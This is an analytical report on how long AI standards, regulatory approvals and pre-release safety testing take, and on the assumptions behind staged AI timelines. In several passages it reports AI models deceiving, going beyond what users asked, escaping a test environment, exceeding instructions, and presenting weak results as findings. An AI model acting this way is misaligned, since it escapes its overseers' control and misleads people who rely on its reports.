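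Judging by the dates, the EU could save time without giving up the public enquiry, which took only three months. Publishing drafts earlier might even help, because JTC 21 would then have learned of the objections to EN 18286 before spending more than two years on it. The Commission's October proposal would instead set clearer deadlines, make more use of specifications written elsewhere, and let companies rely on interim texts while they wait for the full standard.

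### Whether AI has made it faster

There is little public evidence that AI tools have shortened any of these steps. CEN and CENELEC's October 2025 measures to speed up the work relied on a smaller drafting group and fewer votes, and their announcement did not mention using AI tools. AI could plausibly help translate text, sort comments and check that terms are consistent across a set of standards.

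The ISO timetable limits how much time AI could save. If AI made all the writing and revision on the default path instant, the committee's comment period, translation, enquiry and publication would still take 44 weeks, so the total would fall from 36 months to about 10. Instant translation would reduce that to about 8. To save more, ISO would have to shorten the voting and publication periods. A language model can draft answers to 1,288 comments in an afternoon, but the national bodies that made the comments still have to accept the answers, so even 10 months is optimistic.

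## How long it takes to deploy AI in compliance with rules

Once a law or standard is in force, a company has to show that its product complies. It usually begins with a gap analysis, which compares its current practices with the rules. It then writes the missing documentation and tests the product. An outside body assesses the evidence, and a regulator or certifier decides whether to approve the product. After release, the company has to watch for problems and report serious ones. It often has to seek approval again before making important changes.

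Some of this work can run in parallel. Suppose the gap analysis takes one month, documentation four, testing five, outside assessment six and approval one. The steps take 17 months if the company does them one after another, and 13 if it tests the product while it writes the documentation. In the second case, AI that wrote the documents instantly would save no time, because the company would still be waiting for the tests.

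Published figures mostly cover assessment and approval, because regulators record when an application arrives and when they decide. Companies rarely publish how long they spent preparing, so the official figures usually understate the total time.

### Medical AI in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised its first AI-enabled medical device in 1995. How long a review takes depends on how new and how risky the device is. The table combines data from two papers. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* covers 952 devices up to mid-2024, and *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* covers 168 devices from 2024.

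| Route | Used for | Median review, 1995 to mid-2024 | Median review, 2024 |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 510(k) | Devices similar to one already on sale | 134 days | 151 days |
| De Novo | New kinds of device with low or moderate risk | 264 days | 372 days |
| Premarket approval | The riskiest devices | 349 days | |

About 97% of the 952 devices took the 510(k) route. Only 23 took the De Novo route and four had premarket approval, so the medians for those two routes are less reliable. Individual reviews in 2024 took from 23 to 887 days. Both studies leave out applications that the FDA refused or companies withdrew.

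Innolitics' *2025 Year in Review* lists 295 FDA clearances in 2025, with a median review time of 142 days, and raises the possibility that the FDA's own use of AI made reviews faster. The median differs by only nine days from the 2024 figure, which comes from a separate count, and that is too small a difference to show that AI had an effect.

If the time horizon of the best models doubles every 3.6 months, it grows about 2.5-fold during a 142-day review. A device built on one of those models could already be outdated when it goes on sale.

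The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and generally requires a new submission when the device needs changing. A company that improved its model twice a year and waited 142 days each time would spend 284 days of the year with a better version that it could not sell.

Manufacturers can avoid some of this delay with a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes they intend to make and how they will check the results. If the FDA accepts the plan, they can make those changes without another review. Because manufacturers have to specify the changes in advance, a plan probably suits retraining on new data better than switching to a different model.

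This shortcut itself took about five years to arrive, from a discussion paper in 2019 to final guidance in 2024, according to *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*. Few companies use it so far. The software company IntuitionLabs reports that 10.2% of new AI clearances had a change plan by 2025, and RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, describes a study that calls the low uptake a "missed opportunity". The FDA still prefers these plans to exemptions. Carey, in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, reports that the agency refused to exempt some radiology software from review and suggested change plans instead.

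### European certificates

In the EU, independent organisations called notified bodies assess most medical devices that need outside approval. All 51 of them answered the European Commission's *Notified Bodies NB survey* (2025). According to IPN's *New EC survey reveals slow progress in MDR and IVDR certifications*, 60% of notified bodies take 13 to 18 months to certify a manufacturer's quality management system together with a product, and 29% take 19 to 24 months. These times start when the manufacturer and the notified body sign a contract. Reaching a contract takes up to two months more, according to IPN's *EU Survey Highlights Certification Bottlenecks Under MDR and IVDR*. The figures cover all medical devices, not only those with AI.

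On average, a certification application is with the manufacturer for 58% of the time and with the notified body for the rest. In a 15-month process, that is almost nine months with the manufacturer and a little over six with the notified body. If notified bodies worked twice as fast, certification would still take about a year.

A 2026 EU regulation limits how long notified bodies may take. I3CGLOBAL's *EU MDR & IVDR Update* lists 30 days for reviewing the application and signing the contract, 120 for auditing the quality management system, 90 for reviewing the technical documentation and 20 for the decision. These add up to 260 days in sequence, or 170 if the audit and the documentation review run at the same time. If the limits count only the notified body's own time, the average notified body already meets them, and the regulation will mainly speed up the slowest cases.

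Manufacturers also have to queue for medical device certification. *Survey Results from Team Notified Body on the MDR and IVDR* reports that members of the notified bodies' association had received 25,978 applications under the medical device law by the end of 2025 and issued 13,953 certificates. Many AI-enabled devices will also have to meet the AI Act's postponed high-risk rules, which will give these assessors more to check.

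### Cloud services for the US government

FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, checks the security of cloud services, including AI services, before US agencies use them. Knox Systems' *FedRAMP AI Prioritization* gives average authorisation times of 223 days in fiscal year 2023 and 289 days in 2024, when about 90 services were waiting. The General Services Administration, which runs the programme, reported a longer average of more than a year in mid-2024, falling to about five weeks by August 2025 (GSA, 2025).

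That looks like a reduction of about 90%, but the two figures may not measure the same thing. FedRAMP (2025) described the five weeks as a typical review time, which would leave out the months a company spends preparing and having its security assessed. The sources also disagree about the average before the reform, perhaps because they too measure different things.

The programme has become faster, though. By July, it had authorised 114 services in fiscal year 2025, more than twice as many as in the whole previous year. By September, it had cleared the backlog for its traditional process and cut the final review to under 30 days (FedRAMP, 2025). It had also launched a new process, FedRAMP 20x, which replaces much of the paperwork with automated checks. It authorised the first services in the 20x pilot within four months. GSA (2025) announced that FedRAMP would prioritise conversational AI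 services that could meet the pilot's requirements within two months of qualifying. The pilot became a formal route in 2026, according to the compliance company Secureframe.

Much of the old delay therefore came from queueing and paperwork, which a government can reduce without new technology. The early pilot is weaker evidence about the most sensitive systems, because it covered services at the lowest security level. Authorisation at the highest level had often taken one to three years.

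### Replacing the internet's cryptography

A deadline can also require organisations to replace technology they already use. Much of the encryption on the internet relies on mathematical problems that a large quantum computer could solve. In December 2016 NIST asked for replacements, known as post-quantum cryptography, that would resist such a computer. It published the first three standards in August 2024, seven years and eight months later.

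Cryptographers needed much of that time to attack the candidates. In 2022, nearly five years after the candidate SIKE was submitted, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke it with an attack that took about an hour on an ordinary computer. If the competition had been shorter, SIKE might have become part of a standard.

Organisations then had to switch. NIST's draft plan of November 2024 would have allowed the older methods until 2035. Some technology companies planned to move sooner. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, set a target of 2029 to match Google's, according to quantum.security.

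New findings made the switch to quantum-resistant encryption more urgent in December 2026. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) asked operators of national security systems to switch faster, a month before a January 1 deadline. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*, gives two of the agency's reasons: adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages, and some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later.

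Three days after the NSA's announcement, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography now in use. The weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and the companies say there is no immediate threat to the public. Both companies still moved up their own switch to post-quantum cryptography from "several years out" to the first half of 2027, and they plan to finish critical systems earlier.

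AiSeek's *Anthropic and OpenAI Move AI Safeguard Migration* (2026), a news summary, gives the start of 2031 as a goal for US and British organisations in general.

| Whose target | Date | Time since the 2024 standards |
|---|---|---:|
| NIST's draft plan | 2035 | About 11 years |
| US and British authorities | Start of 2031 | About 6 years |
| Google and Cloudflare | 2029 | About 5 years |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | First half of 2027 | Under 3 years |

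Anthropic and OpenAI have given themselves less than seven months for work they had expected to take years. They have not done it yet, but the plan is plausible because the standards are finished and other companies already use them. Cloudflare has offered post-quantum protection for exchanging encryption keys since 2022, and over 65% of the human traffic on its network was using it when the company set its 2029 target. If researchers had found the same weaknesses in 2020, companies would have had no finished standards to switch to.

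Urgency also does less to speed up steps that depend on other organisations. The harder part of the switch to post-quantum cryptography is authentication, which uses digital signatures and certificates to prove that a website or program is genuine. According to Digital Watch, Google plans to set its requirements for issuers of quantum-resistant web certificates by the third quarter of 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI could therefore finish their own work on time and still rely on older certificates when people visit their websites. Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), which seven other technology companies also signed, promises help for organisations making the change, many of which have older equipment and fewer engineers.

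### Frontier models before release

Companies usually decide for themselves when a new AI model is ready for the public. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), company staff first use the model for weeks or months while they test and improve it. OpenAI spent six months on safety research and other preparation before it released GPT-4.

Outside testers get much less time. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* lists three weeks of testing by METR for GPT-5 and three working days by AISI for Claude Opus 4.6. Under the EU's code of practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. An AI model compiled the list, and miclchen checked only parts of it. Companies have also published no testing time for many other models. But if these cases are typical, following the code's guideline would add a few weeks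 to a release.

Regulation has delayed only a minority of releases so far. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examined 375 releases by four companies between 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the US, the companies delayed or withheld 11% of them in the EU and 7% in the UK. GovAI attributes 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation, usually data protection law. It found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any of them, but the Act's rules for general-purpose models became enforceable only in August 2026.

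Security concerns have also become a reason for delay. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only a few large companies access to Claude Mythos because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, according to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026). In June the US government asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages and approve access one customer at a time, according to Stan's *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (2026).

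OpenAI called off the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of results from its own tests. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked without checking with them. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the public got a new Astra model only about a month later than planned.

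### Why internal use can continue

Withholding a model from customers does not by itself stop a company's researchers from using it. Most approval rules apply when a company sells a product or lets others rely on it. The EU's code of practice and laws in California and New York also cover internal use, but they require plans and risk reports rather than advance approval.

Public release also adds risk, because it gives access to people who want to misuse the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes alignment tests and close monitoring for internal deployment, and protection against large-scale misuse for external deployment. A model could therefore be ready for staff months before it is ready for customers. This argument is weaker for GPT-6.1 Astra, because a deceptive model is also dangerous inside the company. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said its development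 had to be safe both inside and outside the company.

Companies may also have commercial reasons not to release their best models. One researcher interviewed by Field and colleagues expected companies to withhold their large models and sell smaller ones trained from them, because large models are expensive to run and competitors could copy them by training on their answers.

Internal use matters for timelines because it includes the work that improves AI. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) lists AI research, engineering and producing training data among these tasks. It also points out that a company can use a publicly released model for this work, so a model's release date shows little about its role in research. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) suggests that internal systems may have fewer safety constraints than public ones, though it calls this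 speculative.

A fixed release delay creates a larger gap between internal and public models when progress is faster. Suppose a company's models gain 10 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index and reach the public four months after staff get them. Staff then have models about 3 points better than the public's. If the pace doubles, the same delay produces a gap of about 7 points. If compliance then adds another six months, the gap grows to about 17 points.

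Delaying public deployment would not necessarily slow the company's research. Research might even speed up at first, because the company could run experiments on chips that would have served customers, although lost revenue would eventually limit how many more chips it could buy. In *Beware delaying public deployment*, aifuturesnotes argues that a large gap between internal and public models leaves society less able to understand and respond to AI and concentrates power in the companies with the best models.

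Safety measures can slow internal work too. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused training in the summer after an unreleased model escaped from its test environment. Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the company paused training of its most advanced models again in September, after AI agents had exceeded their instructions.

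OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on the day it confirmed it was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. The paper argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This requirement would make compliance part of AI research itself. For example, if each run had to wait for a 20-business-day assessment, a six-month development cycle with one such run would take about 15% longer.

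## The assumptions in timelines built from stages

Once a forecaster has estimated how long each stage will take, whether it is a technical milestone or a round of approvals, the obvious way to build a timeline is to put the stages in sequence and add up their durations. This works only under certain assumptions about how the stages are related, and several of those are doubtful for AI.

### Adding durations and multiplying probabilities

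Suppose a timeline has three stages, and the length of each follows a lognormal distribution with a median of one year. The logarithm of the length then follows a bell curve, so the length itself has a long right tail. If that bell curve has a standard deviation (sigma) of 1, about two thirds of such stages last between 4 months and 2.7 years, and one in ten lasts more than 3.6 years.

Adding the three medians gives three years. That is the correct median for the total if the stages run long or short together, so that when the first takes twice as long as expected, the others do too. If the lengths are independent, the median total is about 3.9 years, because a stage can overrun by many years but can't finish more than a year early.

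| How the stages are related | Median total | Chance of finishing within three years |
|---|---:|---:|
| One after another, independent | 3.9 years | 34% |
| One after another, partly linked (correlation of 0.5) | 3.5 years | 43% |
| One after another, moving together | 3.0 years | 50% |
| All starting at once, independent | 2.3 years | 65% |

In the last row, the total is the length of the slowest stage. A forecaster who adds up the lengths of overlapping stages will therefore get a date that is too late.

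The stages of AI progress are probably linked to some degree, because the same chips, money and staff drive all of them. When the AI Futures Project found that events were moving at 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, it also applied that pace to the scenario's year-long takeoff, which then ran from late 2027 to mid-2029. But a slow first stage could also shorten the second, because a company that needs two extra years to automate coding will have far more chips when it starts automating the rest of research.

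Multiplying probabilities can mislead in the other direction. If an outcome requires four steps and each has an 80% chance, the product is 41%, but that is the right answer only if the steps are independent. If a single cause, such as a collapse in investment, would block all four and nothing else could block any of them, the chance is 80%. If no two of the steps would fail in the same circumstances, the chance is 20%.

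A forecaster can avoid the problem by estimating each step on the assumption that the earlier ones have already happened. Success at one step usually makes the next more likely, so the figures might be 80%, 90%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 65%. Steps can also turn out to be unnecessary. If there is an even chance of finding a way around the third step whenever it fails, the chance of getting past it rises from 80% to 90%, and the original 41% becomes 46%. A long list of requirements can make almost any outcome look unlikely if the forecaster doesn't consider which ones AI developers could do without.

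### Stages out of order

Some milestones have a fixed order by definition. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) must qualify as an Automated Coder, so it cannot arrive before the Automated Coder milestone. In most other cases, the order is a prediction.

In many timelines, AI automates research and progress then accelerates. The mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic argument for this in 1965, writing that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could design better machines. Cunningham and colleagues respond that it might not, because ideas could become harder to find or the self-improvement loop could run short of something it needs. They also distinguish research that AI could do as well and as cheaply as people from research that companies have handed over to it, since regulation or slow adoption could keep people in their jobs.

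Some acceleration can also come before full automation. METR estimates that Anthropic's pace of progress had doubled by October 2026, while people were still running the research. A timeline that treats full automation and acceleration as successive stages will therefore misdate one of them.

It is equally uncertain where robots and factories belong in the sequence. *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* (Cotra, 2026) describes a "fast takeoff" view, on which AI improves its own software to an extraordinary level within months, while physical technology hardly changes until afterwards. On the "slow takeoff" view, the feedback loop becomes powerful only once machines also do the physical work of the AI industry, so people would see the effects in factories before AI had fully automated science. A timeline that lists robots after superintelligence therefore assumes something close to the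 fast takeoff view.

Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence: scaling up existing systems, finding a new approach to AI, combining many AI systems into a collective, and recursive improvement. These could all happen in parallel. Some stages do have to happen in order, since robots can't run a chip factory before anyone has built the robots. That justifies a fixed sequence for stages with such prerequisites, but not for every milestone that seems to come naturally after another.

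### Stages without a clear end

A forecaster who adds up stages also has to know when each one ends. Mowshowitz points out that recursive self-improvement will not begin at a precise moment, but still finds it useful to speak of a point at which it has clearly begun. This is reasonable in conversation, but two people can place that point many months apart.

Anthropic's figures show how much a forecast date can depend on the definition of automated research. Patel reports that Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. If the share follows an S-curve through those two points, it takes about eight months to go from 50% to 99%. A forecaster who counts research as automated once AI leads half of it would therefore give a date about eight months earlier than one who waits for 99%, even if they agree about everything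 else. A forecaster who waits for the highest level of automation on Anthropic's chart has no trend to extend, because that level was still at 0% in September.

A precise definition of a stage helps, but the usual definitions imagine a company choosing between its staff and its AI. No company actually has to make that choice, so a stage could end without anyone noticing. METR thinks Anthropic may have crossed its early warning threshold by July 2026, though the company believed at the time that it had not.

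Stages without clear ends also tend to overlap. Researchers can start using AI to choose experiments while it still makes mistakes in code, so a timeline that places the research stage entirely after the coding stage will count some months twice.

### From checkable problems to research judgement

Most timelines in which AI moves quickly from coding to research assume that its success on tasks with checkable answers will carry over to deciding what to investigate. Patel makes the best recent case for this, citing the transformer, the 2017 design behind most of today's language models. Researchers already knew its main technique, attention, and the AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks they could have invented the transformer two years earlier. If so, a persistent AI that combined known ideas might have found it without any unusual insight.

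The example relies on hindsight. In 2015 the ingredients of the transformer were mixed in with thousands of other ideas that led nowhere, and testing each combination would have used computing power. Choosing among them takes research taste. The experiments on open-ended research are more direct evidence. In them, the agents chose easy tests and presented weak results as findings. Cunningham and colleagues also consider that AI might become excellent at some kinds of algorithmic improvement but remain poor at others that progress depends on.

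In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) answers a reader who uses AI at work every day and sees nothing like the predicted takeover. Patel agrees that current models lack basic learning abilities, which limits their usefulness, and calls it totally wrong to think that a system like GPT-6 can automate all office work. The prediction therefore depends on AI research being easier to automate than most office jobs. That is plausible for the parts of research that involve quick, cheap experiments, but much less certain for decisions that take a full-scale training run to test.

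### Growth in compute and data

Timelines usually assume that companies will keep adding chips quickly. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total number of AI chips is growing 3.3-fold a year. They warn that power, capital or the size of the economy could slow this growth, and that better algorithms have so far come with growing compute.

With the growth factors that Genewein and colleagues use, effective compute grows 11.25-fold a year, or a thousandfold in just under three years. If spending on hardware stopped rising but chips and algorithms kept improving at their present rates, growth would fall to 4.5-fold a year and a thousandfold increase would take about 4.6 years. Algorithmic progress would probably slow too, which would lengthen the delay. A fall in investment would also affect every later stage at once, which is another reason not to treat the stages as independent.

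Data could also run short, as Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* argues about fully automated AI development. A stronger version of the argument, about the whole economy, is that today's algorithms might need millions of recorded examples of people doing each job, which could take decades to collect.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) replies that automated researchers would first invent algorithms that learn from less data, so nobody would have to automate the economy with today's algorithms. The essay concludes that a shortage of data would slow an intelligence explosion but not stop it from accelerating. This is a good reply for the stages after automated research. It is weaker support for the claim that AI can reach that point, because companies have to train the first automated researchers with the methods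 and data they have by then.

There is also a limit on how quickly one stage can follow another. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) studies the generation time, the time an improvement takes to go once around the feedback loop. Suppose each generation takes six months, the first doubles AI's abilities, the next quadruples them, and the multiplier keeps doubling. After two years, abilities are 1,024 times higher. This growth is much faster than exponential, but abilities remain finite at every date. Ord shows that they can become infinite in finite time only if the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero. A timeline in which each stage is much shorter than the last therefore needs an explanation of how companies will train and test new models in weeks, then days.

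### Deliberate delay

Many forecasters assume that nobody will slow AI down on purpose, partly because politics is hard to predict and partly because competition discourages restraint. But OpenAI twice paused some of its training in 2026, and Brinsa reports that in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. OpenAI has also written that "we should not pursue" fully autonomous self-improvement unless it can be done safely.

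A pause by one company might not change the date much. In early 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that the leading American company was no more than two months ahead of its rivals. If the leader stopped for six months and nobody else did, a different company would build the first automated researcher about two months late. The lead may have grown if Anthropic really has doubled its pace. Mowshowitz notes that coordinated action by companies or governments could have a much larger effect.

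Assuming no delay is harmless if a forecaster states the assumption and readers remember it. It causes problems when a timeline combines a technical date based on that assumption with a safety rule meant to cause delay.

### Naam's missing explosion

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam accepts that AI already helps to improve itself, and he expects progress to be very fast compared with other technologies. But in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, Naam (2026) estimates that the feedback loop would have to be about 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself.

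Smith (2026) summarises the case in four points in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* OpenAI's data show AI automating only short pieces of research. Each gain in AI's ability should speed up research by less than the previous one. Keeping up the pace takes exponentially more money and compute. There was no sign yet that progress was accelerating.

A follow-up, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (Naam, 2026), argues that large teams of AI agents are less effective than many people believe. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* similarly argues that friction grows as a company uses more agents and compute on a problem, with more of the work lost or repeated. It predicts that AI progress will look closer to a straight line than an exponential in retrospect.

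Naam's estimate of 5 to 10 times is less secure than the general argument. It uses the model by Cunningham and colleagues, whose own rough figures (9% per ECI point, with 15% needed) imply a shortfall of only 1.7 times. They also thought the 9% was rising. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reached the opposite result a few weeks later. It separates two effects of progress: AI can do more research tasks, and it does more work per unit of compute on the tasks it can already do. The best estimates for both were high enough for a software-driven explosion. But the estimate for efficiency was 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52, so the data are consistent with either a loop that fades or one that runs away.

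METR's November estimates (a doubling at Anthropic and 1.4x across all developers' models) weakened Naam's claim that progress was not accelerating. According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR also saw no strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, although Anthropic redacted the supporting details.

Naam's argument about cost holds up better. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whose November analysis Smith describes, agree that progress has accelerated but find that each further unit of progress requires more research spending than the last. A company can go faster for several years by spending more, then slow down when it can no longer raise the money. The low success rates on OpenAI's longer tasks are also unaffected, since METR's assessment mostly covered tasks with clear answers. Naam acknowledged that he might be wrong, noting that forecasters had repeatedly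 underestimated AI.

### Narayanan and Kapoor on slow diffusion

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI may be a "normal technology". As Genewein and colleagues describe this view, AI could have profound effects, but they would be no larger than those of the internet or smartphones and would happen slowly enough for societies to adapt. The slow part is diffusion, in which people and organisations change how they work to use what AI can do.

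In September 2026 Narayanan applied similar reasoning to AI research, in response to Anthropic's chart of automation levels. Giving AI a task, automating that task, automating a whole process, speeding up progress, and setting off an intelligence explosion are separate steps, and none guarantees the next. The precedent is software engineering, where a year earlier many people had expected output to explode and engineers to become obsolete once AI wrote nearly all the code. Many teams have since reached that point, but they still need engineers. They release software moderately faster, and it is unclear how much their users have gained.

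Narayanan expects the same at AI companies. If people understand a piece of work well enough to specify it as a task, they can hand it to AI. They are left with the work between tasks, which is hard to define but essential. Humans would then remain a bottleneck even if AI automated every task. Narayanan also worries that researchers who all use similar models will have similar ideas, which will slow the field even as each researcher becomes more productive.

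However, an AI company is an unusually favourable place for diffusion because it builds the tools, its staff know how to use them, and it needs no regulator's approval to try them on its own research. METR also measured how quickly Anthropic's models improved rather than how much code its staff wrote, so its findings are evidence of faster progress in the sense Narayanan cares about, at least on benchmarks.

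The rest of the argument still holds. METR did not test whether AI can do the work between tasks, and we can't infer from a faster pace at Anthropic how quickly hospitals, factories or governments will adopt the company's products.

### Erdil, Kokotajlo and the software loop

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. In their discussion with Patel, Erdil traced the difference mainly to one step, often called a software-only singularity, the idea that AI could keep improving itself many times over with a fixed stock of chips and roughly fixed real-world data, perhaps making ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to give such a singularity more than a 10% to 20% chance over the next three years.

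Kokotajlo thinks full automation of AI research is slightly more likely than not in 2027, and that progress would then probably accelerate a lot. He and Erdil could agree on when research will be automated and still reach their different totals. Suppose both gave automation a 75% chance of arriving before 2029 (an invented figure). If Kokotajlo thought there was a 70% chance that an explosion would follow in time, his total would be about 52%. If Erdil put that chance at 27%, his total would be about 20%. In that case, better forecasts of when AI will automate research would not help settle the disagreement.

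METR's assessment doesn't settle it either. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic, but Anthropic's compute was still growing. Nobody has observed what happens when compute stays fixed, which is what the software-only argument is about. Kokotajlo expects weaknesses such as AI's need for large amounts of data to disappear fairly quickly once progress accelerates. This could well happen, but only if those weaknesses do not prevent the acceleration.

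Their predictions for 2027 will be easier to check. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the online store Steam and robots that do simple physical jobs, such as folding laundry, at about human speed.

### Equal AI dates, different futures

In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), the philosopher Dan Williams separates claims about where AI is heading from claims about how fast and how far it will go. He discusses three predictions: that AI will soon improve itself, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will soon transform the world. A sceptic can accept the direction of each prediction while doubting its speed.

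Cotra suspects that the most important disagreement is now about the last step. Many people who worry little about AI also expect AGI soon, but think AGI will take a very long time to transform the physical world. Cotra suggests asking how fast technologies such as batteries, materials and spacecraft would improve if, from 2028, AI could do all the intellectual work of their scientists and engineers. The table uses an invented rate for each of the three kinds of answer and assumes that the rate stays constant from mid-2028.

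| View | Years of progress per calendar year | When a century of progress is complete | Technological lead from being six months ahead |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| No takeoff | 1.2 | 2111 | 7 months |
| Slow takeoff | 20 | 2033 | 10 years |
| Fast takeoff | 400 | Late 2028 | 200 years |

Even if the three forecasters behind these rows agreed on every AI milestone up to 2028, they would still disagree about whether the first country to reach those milestones could dominate the others, and whether a delay of a year or two would be worthwhile. Progress would be extremely fast by historical standards even under the "slow" view.

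Definitions of AGI can exaggerate this difference. Cotra notes that people who expect AGI within a year or two often mean something milder by the term, so the period between their AGI and superintelligence looks longer than under a stricter definition. Readers comparing two staged timelines should therefore look at which physical changes each predicts and when, as well as the dates of AGI.

### Which standards would be ready

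Timelines that include rules also assume that the rules will be finished before the technology they are meant to govern. Suppose automated AI research arrives at the end of December 2027, in line with the more aggressive November forecasts. The table shows when different kinds of text would be finished if each got its official go-ahead in December 2026 and then took as long as the earlier example did after its own go-ahead.

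| Kind of text | Earlier example | Months | Finished | Ready in time? |
|---|---|---:|---|---|
| Voluntary minimum standards | White House accord (planned) | 4 | April 2027 | Yes |
| Addition to existing guidance | NIST generative AI profile | 9 | September 2027 | Yes |
| Code of practice | EU code for general-purpose AI | 11 | November 2027 | Yes, by about a month |
| New risk framework | NIST AI Risk Management Framework | 25 | January 2029 | No |
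| International standard | ISO's default path | Up to 36 | December 2029 | Probably not |
| Harmonised European standard | EN 18286 | 41 | May 2030 | No |

ISO's shortest path takes about nine months, plus 12 weeks for members to vote on the proposal. A standard could just about be ready by the end of 2027, but only if an almost finished draft already existed and few countries objected to it. NIST's work on AI agents has a better chance, because NIST already asked for comments in January 2026. Its earlier framework took 18 months from that step (the 25 months in the table also count the time before it). At the same pace, the agent work would finish in mid-2027.

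The texts that would be ready are voluntary or relatively general, and companies would not necessarily be following them. If companies needed six months to change their practices and have the results checked, only the four-month standards would be in effect by the end of 2027.

The slower standards would also face a technical problem. If time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would grow about 2,700-fold in the 41 months that EN 18286 took. Even at the older rate of one doubling every seven months, they would grow 58-fold. A committee that chose its tests at the start would be writing them for much weaker AI systems than its standard would eventually cover. Requirements about record-keeping, responsibility and who can stop a training run would stay useful longer than a fixed list of tests.

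These results depend on the date assumed for automated research. If research parity arrives around early 2031, Greenblatt's spring median, every text in the table would be finished before then, though the European standard would be finished less than a year before. Starting the slow standards now therefore makes sense even for someone who expects AI to automate research in 2027, because that forecast could easily be several years too early.

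The European Union's high-risk rules start applying to listed uses in the same month, but they do not cover the general-purpose models that would do AI research. A harmonised standard for those models would be about two and a half years late in this scenario. The Commission's proposal to let companies rely on interim texts would shorten the gap if someone started writing one for automated research within the next few months.
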